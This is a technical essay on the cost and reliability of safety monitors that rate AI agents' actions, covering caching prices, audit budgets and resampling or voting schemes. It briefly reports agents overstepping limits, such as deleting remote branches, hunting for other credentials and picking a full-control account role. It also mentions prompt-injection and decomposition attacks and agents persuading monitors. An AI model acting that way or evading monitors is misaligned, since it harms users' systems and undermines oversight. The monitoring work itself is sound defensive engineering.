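# Compute budgets for ensembled and resampled safety monitors of language-model agents

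## What a monitor rates and why its ratings vary

A safety monitor is a model that reads what an AI agent does, or is about to do, and rates how dangerous it is. Companies that run agents use the ratings to block risky actions or to pick out sessions for a person to review. A single rating is unreliable because the same monitor can give the same action a 4 on one run and a 7 on the next, and it repeats some mistakes on every run. The usual remedy is to collect several ratings, from the same model or from different ones, which multiplies the compute used on every action. Whether the extra ratings are worth that compute depends on the kinds of errors in a single rating.

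### Agents, actions and trajectories

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and writes either text or a tool call, which is a request to an outside program to do something such as run a command, send an email or fetch a web page. The software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools. The trajectory is the full record of the session, including every message, tool call and result.

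For a monitor, one action is roughly one tool call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent, treats a chain of commands joined on one line as a single action. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the monitor has to judge what the script does, because the command that starts it may look harmless. Many calls never reach the monitor, so a session has fewer rated actions than tool calls. Claude Code does not rate file reads or text searches, because they change nothing.

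Dangerous actions often look like ordinary work. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent went on to delete branches on the remote server. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that needed to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control of the account. These agents were overeager, but the same actions could also come from an honest misunderstanding, from a model with goals of its own, or from prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. One blocking rule can cover all these causes, since the remedy in every case is to stop the action.

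### From an action to a verdict

Monitors differ in how much of the trajectory they see. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) lays out a range that starts with only a fixed policy and the proposed call, adds the user's request, then the earlier calls, then summaries of their results, and ends with the whole transcript. The user's request matters a great deal because a command that one user wanted can be a disaster for another. Further context takes more compute to read, and tool results can carry an attacker's text into the monitor as well as the agent. Claude Code's monitor reads only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a call.

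The monitor then needs instructions for turning what it reads into a number. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) includes a prompt for detecting exposed passwords and access keys. The prompt tells the model to summarize the situation, separate what the agent did from what the user pasted in, and list every credential in the transcript before giving a severity score from 1 to 10. A rubric explains each score. A key plainly marked as a test dummy lowers the score, and a working administrator key in a public repository raises it. Apollo's monitor grades a whole trajectory at once, whereas Pramod and colleagues' monitors rate suspicion message by message as the trajectory unfolds, also on a ten-point scale.

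A monitor flags an action when its score reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 6, it flags every action that scores 6 or more, and the first flag in a trajectory stops the agent or triggers a review. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones. A ten-point scale allows few thresholds. If 3% of harmless actions score 10, any threshold that flags anything also flags at least that 3%. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum false-positive rate saturation. Other monitors answer "safe" or "dangerous" instead of giving a score, so the wording of the prompt determines how readily they flag an action.

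### Before the action or after it

A blocking monitor delays an action until the monitor has rated it. The agent proposes a call, the monitor rates it, and the surrounding software either runs the call or returns a refusal. After a refusal, the agent tries something else or a person steps in. Claude Code's monitor works this way, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

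With a blocking monitor, the agent waits for each rating. If a rating takes three seconds and a session has 40 rated actions, the monitor adds two minutes. Running five ratings per action in sequence would add ten minutes. Running them in parallel would add only a little more than two, because the agent waits only for the slowest of the five, but model use would still cost five times as much as with a single rating. A developer can therefore sometimes pay for more ratings without adding much delay, and has to count delay and model use separately when comparing designs.

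An asynchronous monitor reads the record while the agent works or after the session ends. Nobody waits for it, so it can use a slow, thorough model, and the main constraint is money. OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents after the fact. IT Brief UK reported that the company had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, with about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate internal tests.

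A developer who checks actions asynchronously gives up the chance to prevent harm. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents while they work, notes that a severe misstep can grow into an unrecoverable failure before an asynchronous check finishes. How much this matters depends on the action. A company can usually restore an overwritten file from a backup, but it cannot recall data that has been sent to an outside server. Blocking monitors have a similar problem when they pass a doubtful case to a person. If the agent keeps working while the person decides, the refusal may arrive after later steps have built on the action, but if everything stops, one unclear case holds up unrelated work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore says designers should decide in advance whether to pause the action, the trajectory, or more.

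### Rare danger makes errors expensive

Two rates describe a monitor's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Recall is the share of dangerous actions it flags, and those it misses are false negatives. The two rates have different denominators, and in real use there are far more harmless actions than dangerous ones.

Take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It raises 90 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 112 is real. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula for this share, the precision:

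$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate. When $\pi$ is tiny, $F$ dominates. Raising recall from 90% to a perfect 100% in the example lifts precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while a lower false positive rate changes the picture entirely:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
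|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

A monitor's precision on a benchmark can also be misleading, because precision depends on the share of actions that are dangerous. On a test set where half the actions are dangerous, the same monitor as in the first row would reach a precision of 99%.

False alarms also add up within a session. At a rate of 1% per action, a third of harmless sessions with 40 rated actions would have at least one false alarm if flags were independent. The true share would be lower because false alarms tend to cluster in the same sessions, as *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) points out. The harm they do depends on what follows a flag. In Claude Code, a refusal goes back to the agent, which usually finds another route. Claude Code stops the agent and brings in a person only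 after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. A company that shut down the whole session at the first flag would need a far stricter threshold for flagging.

Where a flag leads to a costly review, the limit is the audit budget, the share of activity that a strong model or a person can examine. Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work on AI control (the study of how to get safe use out of a model one does not trust) that set this share at 2% of trajectories. Even 1% is a lot of work. At five minutes each, a person would need about 840 hours to review the roughly 10,000 alarms in the example. With a budget of 1,000 reviews, choosing alarms at random would catch about 9 of the 100 dangerous actions. It makes more sense to raise the threshold until only 1,000 alarms remain and measure the recall at that threshold, so researchers often compare monitors by their recall at a fixed budget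 or false positive rate.

Reviewers also tire. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, compare them to corporate security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day and miss real ones among the false. Raising the threshold for an alert gives reviewers less to check but lets more dangerous actions through, and Caldwell and colleagues argue that in security work a missed violation is worse than a needless refusal. The developer needs better ratings to reduce both the reviewers' workload and the number of missed dangers.

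### Noise and systematic error

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old log files, and the threshold is 6. Five runs of the same monitor on the same text give 5, 7, 5, 4 and 6, so two runs flag the deletion and three let it pass. This run-to-run noise arises because language models generate text by random draws. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A monitor that reasons in writing before it scores makes hundreds of these draws, and an early one can change the reasoning that follows.

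Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the rating stops varying. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that, in practice, models run behind a commercial interface still give varying answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists possible causes: the provider processes requests in batches, stores the model's numbers at reduced precision, and runs arithmetic whose rounding can differ from run to run. Even a repeatable rating can be wrong, because temperature zero may fix the monitor on one of its bad answers.

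Systematic error repeats across runs of the same monitor. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic describes similar misses, in which the monitor correctly identifies the danger but takes the user's remark as consent to it. If the mistake lies in how the monitor reads such remarks, a tenth run will approve the action just as the first did. Systematic error can also affect the whole rating scale. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that some models judge more severely than others across many cases.

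A simple model keeps the two apart. Write the score on run $i$ as

$$s_i = d + b + e_i$$

where $d$ is the score that a careful expert would give, $b$ is the systematic error on this action, and $e_i$ is noise that averages out to zero over many runs. More runs of the same monitor reveal $d + b$ ever more exactly. They never reveal $d$. To change $b$, the developer has to change the model, the prompt or the part of the trajectory that the monitor sees.

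The same false positive rate can result from either kind of error. If the 10,000 false alarms in the example are pure noise, every harmless action has a 1% chance of being flagged on each run. Rating the flagged actions a second time, and raising an alarm only if both ratings flag the action, would then cut the false alarms to about 100. It would also cut the true alarms from 90 to about 81 if the misses are noise as well. If instead 1% of harmless actions belong to a type that the monitor always flags, the second rating uses the same compute but removes none of the 10,000 false alarms. Real monitors make both kinds of error, and one run per action is not enough to determine the proportion.

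Developers respond in five main ways. Resampling asks the same model for the same rating several times and combines the answers to reduce noise. An ensemble combines ratings from different models, in the hope that their systematic errors differ. Early stopping ends the sampling as soon as the ratings so far determine the verdict. A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every action and passes only the actions it flags to a check that uses more. A small trusted monitor, a model that its developers think unlikely to misreport on purpose, can rate every action while the audit budget goes to the few it rates most suspicious.

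## What it costs to rate every action

To compare these designs, a developer needs the price of the simplest monitor, a single model that rates every action once. Providers charge for each token the model reads (input) and charge more for each token it writes (output). The price of monitoring a session therefore depends on how many ratings the monitor makes and how much it reads and writes for each one.

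### The cost formula

Pramod and colleagues put these quantities into a formula for the cost of running a monitor $M$ over a trajectory $\tau$:

$$\text{Cost}(M,\tau) = \kappa_{\text{in}} \sum_{t \in C_M(\tau)} \ell(V_M(\tau_t)) + \kappa_{\text{out}} \cdot N_s \sum_{t \in C_M(\tau)} \ell(o_t)$$

- $C_M(\tau)$ is the cadence, the set of points in the trajectory at which the monitor gives a rating.
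- $V_M(\tau_t)$ is the view, the part of the trajectory up to point $t$ that the monitor reads. The function $\ell$ counts its tokens.
- $o_t$ is what the monitor writes at point $t$, normally a short rationale and a score.
- $N_s$ is the number of samples behind each score.
- $\kappa_{\text{in}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of one input token and one output token.

The formula multiplies only the output term by the number of samples, so it assumes that the model processes the prompt once and then generates as many answers as the developer wants. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can do this, but many commercial interfaces charge for the prompt again with every answer. The formula also has no discount for text the model has already processed, and this omission matters a great deal.

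Pramod and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how much a monitor gains from reading more of a session. It has about 6,200 transcripts of agent sessions, covering prompt injection and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The monitor was Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B-A4B, set to flag at most 10% of harmless sessions. It caught 78% of the decomposition attacks and 82% of the injections when it read only the agent's current message. When it read the whole history before rating the same message, it caught 94% of the decomposition attacks and almost all of the injections. One Gemma model wrote all the transcripts, so the gap in real sessions could be smaller or larger, but the gap measured here is big enough that most developers would want the monitor to read the history.

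A design called extract-and-evaluate uses one call to pick out suspicious quotations and another to score them. It caught about the same share of attacks as a single call with the full history, but used twice as many calls.

Rating only some actions saves money, but the rating can come too late to prevent harm. Pramod and colleagues mark a harm window in each dangerous trajectory, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the tool call that completes the harm. The median window is ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for injections. The two messages are roughly the one in which the agent announces a step and the call that carries it out. A blocking monitor that rated every fifth action would usually miss a two-message window.

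### The reference session

A worked example makes the designs comparable. Take a session with 40 rated actions. The monitor's instructions and scoring rubric are 2,000 tokens long, each action adds 1,000 tokens of new text to the trajectory, and the monitor writes 300 tokens per rating. It reads the rubric and the whole history each time but not its own earlier ratings. At action $t$ it reads $2{,}000 + 1{,}000t$ tokens, which over the session comes to

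$$\sum_{t=1}^{40} (2{,}000 + 1{,}000t) = 900{,}000$$

The rubric and the trajectory total 42,000 tokens, so the monitor reads each token about 21 times on average. A monitor given only the rubric and the latest action would read 3,000 tokens per rating, or 120,000 in all.

The number of tokens the monitor reads grows roughly with the square of the session's length. For 80 actions it would read 3.4 million tokens, nearly four times as many as for 40 actions.

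One unit is the price of one input token at the full rate, and an output token costs five units. The 40 ratings take 12,000 output tokens, which cost 60,000 units. Reading and writing together cost 960,000 units. Reading accounts for 94% of that, mostly for text the monitor has already read.

### How prompt caching works

Prompt caching removes most of that repetition. When a language model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token, called key-value states, and uses them to process later tokens and generate output. A token's states depend only on the text up to that point, so if two prompts begin with the same 20,000 tokens, the provider can compute the states for those tokens once and reuse them.

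In the reference session, this happens:

1. At action 1 the monitor's prompt is the rubric followed by the action, 3,000 tokens in all. The provider processes everything at the full price and stores the states.
2. At action 2 the prompt is the same 3,000 tokens plus 1,000 new ones. The provider looks for the longest stored prefix (an unchanged beginning of the prompt), loads it, and processes only the new text at the full price.
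3. The provider stores the states for the longer prefix, ready for action 3.
4. The model writes its rating from scratch each time. Caching has no effect on how it generates text, so several ratings of the same cached prompt can still differ.

If a cached token costs 10% of a fresh one, the reading bill looks like this:

| Action | Tokens at full price | Tokens from the cache | Units for reading |
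|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 3,100 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 41,000 | 5,100 |
| Whole session | 42,000 | 858,000 | 127,800 |

Including 60,000 units for writing, the session total is 187,800 units, about a fifth of the total without caching. From here on, this total is 1.00, and the total for every other design is a multiple of it.

Caching also weakens the case for hiding the history from the monitor. Without caching, a monitor that reads only the latest action costs 81% less than one that reads everything. With caching, it costs only 42% less, because the discount applies only to the rubric and each new action is still billed at full price. Hiding the history also gives up the detection that the history makes possible.

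Caching makes the repeated reads cost less, but their cost still grows with the square of the session's length. A session of 400 actions, ten times as many as in the reference session, would cost 48 times as much.

### When the cache misses

Prompt caching saves compute only if the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. A timestamp at the top of the rubric would make every later call miss the cache. Replacing old parts of the history with a summary shortens the prompt, but the model then has to process everything after the change again. The safe layout puts the rubric first and appends the trajectory without editing earlier text.

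Stored states also expire. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts with each use, and OpenAI guarantees at least 30 minutes on its newer models. An agent can easily spend more than five minutes running a long test suite or waiting for a person to look at a refusal. If the cache expires just before action 20, the monitor has to read 21,000 tokens at the full price, which adds about 0.10 to the session's cost.

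Both companies also charge 1.25 times the input price for text they store. The standard figures leave this out, and including it would add 10,500 units, or 5.6%, to the cost of the reference session. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage at twice the input price. In a session like this one, that option becomes cheaper overall after about two long pauses around the middle.

The reference session gets 95% of its input from the cache, which is near the top of what a developer should expect. OpenAI describes an example agent with a cache rate above 90%, and a monitor whose rate is about 70% because only its rubric stays fixed while the conversation changes each time. At 90%, the reference session would cost 1.23.

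### Current prices

Small models fit the two price assumptions exactly. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.01 per million cached input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Google uses the same ratios for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Larger models now have deeper cache discounts. Cached input costs 5% of the normal input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and on the two GPT-6.2 models in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. The dollar amounts below include any fee the provider charges for storing text.

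| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached read | Output | Reference session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | 10% | 5 times input | $0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | 10% | 5 times input | $0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | 5% | 5 times input | $0.31 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | 5% | 5 times input | $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 5% | 5 times input | $0.62 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 2.5% | 5 times input | $1.07 |
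| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | 5% | 5 times input | $1.24 |

Some pricing details could make a budget too low. Google will double the Gemini price on January 1, 2027. It also charges for storing cached text, about a cent for an hour-long session of this size. For some of its other models, the output price is six to eight times the input price. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for any prompt over 100,000 tokens, cached text included, and a session that grows like this one would pass that threshold at action 99.

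The choice of model affects the cost more than anything else in the table. Rating the million actions in the earlier example, or 25,000 reference sessions, would cost about $500 with Haiku and about $27,000 with Fable. Pramod and colleagues put the price difference between model tiers at roughly a factor of ten, but Anthropic's highest input price is now 80 times its lowest.

Cheaper models are worse at telling dangerous sessions from harmless ones. In Pramod and colleagues' tests of one model family, Qwen3.5, one monitor read the full history and rated the agent's actions. Its AUC on injections was 0.98 with the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

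An agent that re-reads the same history and writes 300 tokens per action uses as much compute as the monitor if both run on the same model. Rating each action once then doubles the total compute, whereas Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which screen the text going into and out of a chatbot, added about 23%.

### Why five samples need not cost five times as much

Suppose a developer wants five samples of every rating. The cheapest way is a single request that returns five answers. The provider charges for the prompt once and for each answer separately, so with $k$ samples the session costs

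$$127{,}800 + 60{,}000k$$

For five samples this is 427,800 units, or 2.28. Each extra sample adds only its own writing, 0.32.

If every sample is a separate request, the later ones can still read the whole prompt from the cache. Reading all 900,000 tokens at 10% costs 90,000 units, which brings each extra sample to 150,000 units, or 0.80. Five samples cost 787,800 units, or 4.19.

The gap between the two prices shrinks on models with deeper cache discounts. Where cached reads are 5% of the input price, five samples cost 2.66 times as much as a single rating on the same model if they come from one request, and 3.90 times as much if they come from separate requests, again leaving out the storage fee. Where cached reads are 2.5%, the figures are 2.94 and 3.67. Longer sessions widen the gap. At 400 actions and a 10% cache price, reading accounts for nearly the whole bill, so five answers from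 one request cost 1.26 times as much as one.

Whether a developer can get several answers from one request depends on the interface. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface has a setting, n, for the number of answers per request. Its newer Responses interface, which OpenAI recommends for all new projects, returns only one, so five answers take five requests. The evidence on how OpenAI bills for n is thin. In a 2024 forum thread, *Clarification on token pricing for multiple completions (n>1)*, a user quotes OpenAI's documentation, according to which OpenAI charges for the tokens generated across all the answers. A reply in another thread, *How does `n` parameter work in chat completions?*, adds that only the extra output costs more. The older interface may lose some of these savings because, in OpenAI's own tests, Responses made 40% to 80% better use of the cache.

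Google's Gemini models have a similar setting, candidateCount. ZenMux, a company that resells access to models, says that input is typically billed once and that some models allow up to eight answers, though the feature is often only a preview. With Claude, a developer sends separate requests and relies on the cache. Support and billing vary by model, so it is worth checking the token counts returned by one test request before budgeting for 2.28.

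### Delay

A blocking monitor also makes the agent wait while the monitor processes the prompt and then writes the rating one token at a time. Caching can shorten only the prompt processing, and it doesn't always do so. OpenAI notes that a request can get the cached price without reusing the stored states. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, writing a 300-token rating takes three seconds, as in the earlier example, which adds up to two minutes per session.

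Five samples in parallel take little longer than one, but sending them as simultaneous requests loses part of the cache discount. On Claude, a stored prefix becomes available only when the first response starts. Five simultaneous requests can all read the old history from the cache, but each is billed at full price for the newest action, so the cost goes back to exactly 5.00. Anthropic advises developers to wait for the first response to begin before sending the rest.

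| How the five samples run | Cost | Delay per action |
|---|---|---|
| One request with five answers | 2.28 | the slowest rating |
| One request, then four more once it starts to answer | 4.19 | the slowest rating, plus the wait for the first to start |
| Five requests, one after another | 4.19 | all five ratings added together |
| Five separate requests at the same moment | 5.00 | the slowest rating |

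Waiting for the first response to start saves 0.81 per session and probably adds well under a second per action. Running the requests one after another saves nothing more if the developer always makes all five.

Providers also offer faster output at a higher price. On Anthropic's larger models, fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. OpenAI's Ultrafast tier for the GPT-6.2 models costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. Paying for faster output is rarely the best way to save time on a monitor. Fast mode could cut the writing time in the reference session from 120 seconds to 48, at a cost of 2.00. Cutting each rating from 300 tokens to 120 would save the same time and lower the cost to 0.81.

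### Discounts for waiting

An asynchronous monitor can use discounts for slower processing. Anthropic and Google take 50% off input and output prices for batch processing, where the developer submits many requests together and collects the results later. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests on some models if it has up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off if it has up to eight.

The reference session would cost 0.50 at half price, but only if the cache still works. If a developer submits all 40 ratings together, most of them may run before any stored prefix exists. With no cache hits, the batch would cost 480,000 units, or 2.56, far more than rating each action immediately with caching. The cache saves more than the batch discount, so a developer should check the hit rate before moving ratings to a batch.

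A better use of the delay is to read the finished trajectory once. One pass over the 42,000 tokens with a single 300-token rating costs 0.23, or 0.12 in a batch, and needs no caching. The developer gets one score for the session instead of 40, and only after any harm has happened.

### Shorter ratings

Output tokens make up less than 2% of the tokens in the reference session but, with caching, 32% of its cost. Replacing the 300-token rating with a 30-token verdict would reduce the session's cost to 0.71. Even a one-word verdict would not reduce it below 0.68, because the monitor still has to process its input.

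Longer outputs could raise the cost by much more. Pramod and colleagues estimate that prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning multiply the output by ten to a hundred. The reference session would cost 3.88 at ten times the output and about 33 at a hundred times. Models that reason before they answer can add the same cost, because they may write thousands of hidden thinking tokens before a two-line rating, and Google, for example, charges for these as output.

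Pramod and colleagues' results give little reason to use long reasoning by default. They ran one monitor prompt with and without a request to reason step by step, again on Gemma and with at most 10% of harmless sessions flagged. The monitor caught 94.4% of decomposition attacks without reasoning and 94.9% with it. On injections, it caught 22% with reasoning and could not meet the 10% limit at any threshold without it, so both versions are too weak to use there. The monitor was prompted to judge the content of user and tool messages, and reasoning might help more in a monitor that judges the agent's actions.

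Short ratings also make resampling much cheaper when one request can return several ratings. Five 30-token ratings would cost 0.84, less than a single 300-token rating. With separate requests they would cost 2.76, nearly all of it for reading the same prompt five times.

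## Asking the same model several times

The simplest response to a noisy rating is to ask the same model for another. Resampling requires no second model or new prompt, so the developer only has to choose how many ratings to draw and how to combine them.

### Votes and averages

For a majority vote, the developer sends the monitor the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero, so that the runs can differ. In each run, the monitor either writes a verdict of safe or dangerous or gives a score, which the software converts to a verdict by comparing it with the threshold. The software then returns the more common verdict. The method comes from work on reasoning problems, where it is called self-consistency. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, note that 40 samples per problem are common in that work. When a monitor rates every action,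 the compute budget rarely allows more than a few samples per action.

An even number of votes can split equally. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analyses a voting procedure that breaks ties arbitrarily, which is hard to defend when the choice is between blocking an action and running it. A developer can draw an odd number of verdicts, or decide in advance that a tie counts as a flag.

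Score averaging uses the same draws, but the software compares their mean score with the threshold. Pramod and colleagues averaged five samples at temperature 1 for the prompted monitors they ran on their own machines. Their main monitors' scores therefore moved in steps of 0.2, which gives 46 possible values from 1 to 10 instead of ten. They counted an answer with no readable score as a 1, so four scores of 8 and one failed answer would average 6.6. For this reason, a blocking monitor should probably rerun failed answers.

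An average keeps information that a vote discards, because a vote records only which side of the threshold each score falls on. The log-folder deletion, with scores of 5, 7, 5, 4 and 6 and a threshold of 6, passes under both methods, since only two of the five scores reach the threshold and the mean is 5.4. An action with scores of 5, 5, 5, 9 and 10 would also pass the vote, two to three, but the average would flag it because the mean is 6.8.

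*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared these methods for models that grade other models' answers. With five samples per grade, the average agreed more closely with human graders than the median, the most common score or a single rating at temperature zero did, whichever model did the grading. The paper's explanation is that an average can come out at 4.5 when the model's scores are split between 4 and 5. But one outlying score can shift an average. Scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 10 have a mean of 5.2, while the median and the most common score are both 4.

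Finer scores also give the developer more thresholds to choose from. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each action a single whole-number score. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless sessions, which was over the 10% limit. Raising the threshold to 10 flagged no harmless sessions but caught only 55% of decomposition attacks. Averaged scores might have allowed a threshold between 9 and 10. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single whole-number scores and still caught about 96% of the attacks, so coarse scores reduce detection most when many harmless sessions score near the top of the scale.

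### The error that averaging leaves

In the earlier model of a rating, $s_i = d + b + e_i$, averaging leaves the systematic error $b$ as it is and partly cancels the noise. If the runs are independent and the noise on each has variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in an average of $n$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{s} - d)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

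The square root of this is the typical error in points. Suppose the systematic error is 0.8 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6:

| Samples | Noise left in the average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.80 |

Three samples give about two-thirds of the improvement possible from resampling. Five samples cut the typical error by 16% and cost 2.28 to 4.19 times as much as one. If systematic error were 0.6 and noise 0.8, instead of the reverse, five samples would cut the typical error from 1.00 to 0.70, a much larger reduction for the same price.

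A developer can find out which case applies before resampling every action. To measure the noise, the developer can have the model rate a few hundred past actions five times each, calculate the variance of each action's ratings, and average those variances. This requires no labels, but measuring the systematic error requires expert scores for the same actions. The mean squared difference between single ratings and expert scores, minus the noise variance, estimates the average of $b^2$ (plus whatever error the experts make).

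Repetition has mostly brought modest gains for models that grade text. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority vote of three runs was more accurate than a single run on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than the best of the three. Switching sampling off made the ratings repeatable but less accurate. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) used a model to judge whether a transcript preserved the speaker's meaning. Three votes raised the correlation with human scores from 0.8543 to 0.8628, but five votes did worse overall than three.

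There is also some direct evidence that the systematic part is larger. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reran Llama and Gemini judges at four temperatures between 0.1 and 1.0. Their agreement with people barely changed, and differences in how the judges used each grading scale mattered more than sampling randomness. None of these judges rated agent actions, so I would not apply the exact sizes to monitors.

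Raising the temperature to get more varied samples doesn't solve this. Saparkhan and colleagues observed that high-temperature samples often contain nearly the same reasoning in different words, and that such samples can repeat the same errors.

### When more votes make the verdict worse

If a monitor has a large systematic error, averaging more of its answers eventually stops helping. A majority vote can become less accurate as votes are added, because the result in each case moves towards the verdict the monitor gives more than half the time, even if that verdict is wrong.

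Suppose four cases in five are easy and the monitor errs on 5% of runs. The fifth case is hard, and it errs on 70% of runs. The binomial distribution gives the chance that most votes are wrong:

| Votes | Error on easy cases | Error on hard cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 70% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 78% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 84% | 16.8% |
| 7 | under 0.1% | 87% | 17.5% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 90% | 18.0% |
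| No limit | 0% | 100% | 20.0% |

Three votes work best here, and nine are no better than one. Going from one vote to three removes about twice as much error from the easy cases as it adds to the hard ones, but going from three to five removes less than half as much as it adds, because the easy cases have little error left by then.

Chen and colleagues worked out this pattern in 2024. They call a question easy if an unlimited number of calls would settle on the right answer, and hard if it would settle on a wrong one. For questions with two possible answers, when accuracy first rises and then falls, they derive the best number of calls:

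$$n^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of easy questions, $p_1$ is the chance that one call is right on an easy question, and $p_2$ is the chance that it is right on a hard one. In the example, $\alpha = 0.8$, $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, so the formula gives 2.96, which rounds to three votes.

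They also tested GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on real questions. In one set, the model had to sort 500 factual claims into four categories, such as supported or refuted. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. On one hard claim, a single call gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote was almost sure to be wrong.

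Later work found the same effect in other models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, a vote over 64 samples does worse than a single answer on most hard science problems. The paper confirmed the rate on 151 held-out problems with two model families. It also tried two tests that use a few samples to decide which problems to vote on, but neither prevented the losses. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted cases into five groups by difficulty and found that voting helped on the easy ones and was neutral or harmful on the hard ones.

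Reasoning before answering may make wrong majorities more likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise unchanged models and collected 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. The overall damage was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the result. Safety votes can go wrong even without this effect. With only two possible verdicts, all wrong answers match, so the majority is wrong once the error rate on a case passes 50%.

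A total error rate can hide this. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which studies methods that replace the majority answer, counts the errors a method corrects separately from those it introduces. The same count is useful for majority voting itself. Over 1,000 cases in the example, five votes remove about 39 errors on easy cases and add about 27 on hard ones. If the hard cases are dangerous actions that look like ordinary work, the total error rate falls even though recall on those actions drops from 30% to 16%.

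### How many flags should it take?

Much of this damage comes from requiring a majority. A developer can count the flags and choose how many are enough, just as with a score threshold. Suppose the monitor flags harmless actions on 5% of runs and disguised dangerous ones on 30%:

| Rule | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 30% | 5% |
| At least 3 flags out of 5 | 16% | 0.1% |
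| At least 2 flags out of 5 | 47% | 2.3% |
| At least 1 flag out of 5 | 83% | 23% |

Requiring two flags out of five catches more of the dangerous actions than a single rating does, and flags fewer harmless ones. The monitor misses these dangerous actions most of the time, but it flags them six times as often as harmless ones, and extra samples make that difference easier to detect. With enough samples, flagging every action whose flag rate is above, say, 15% would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

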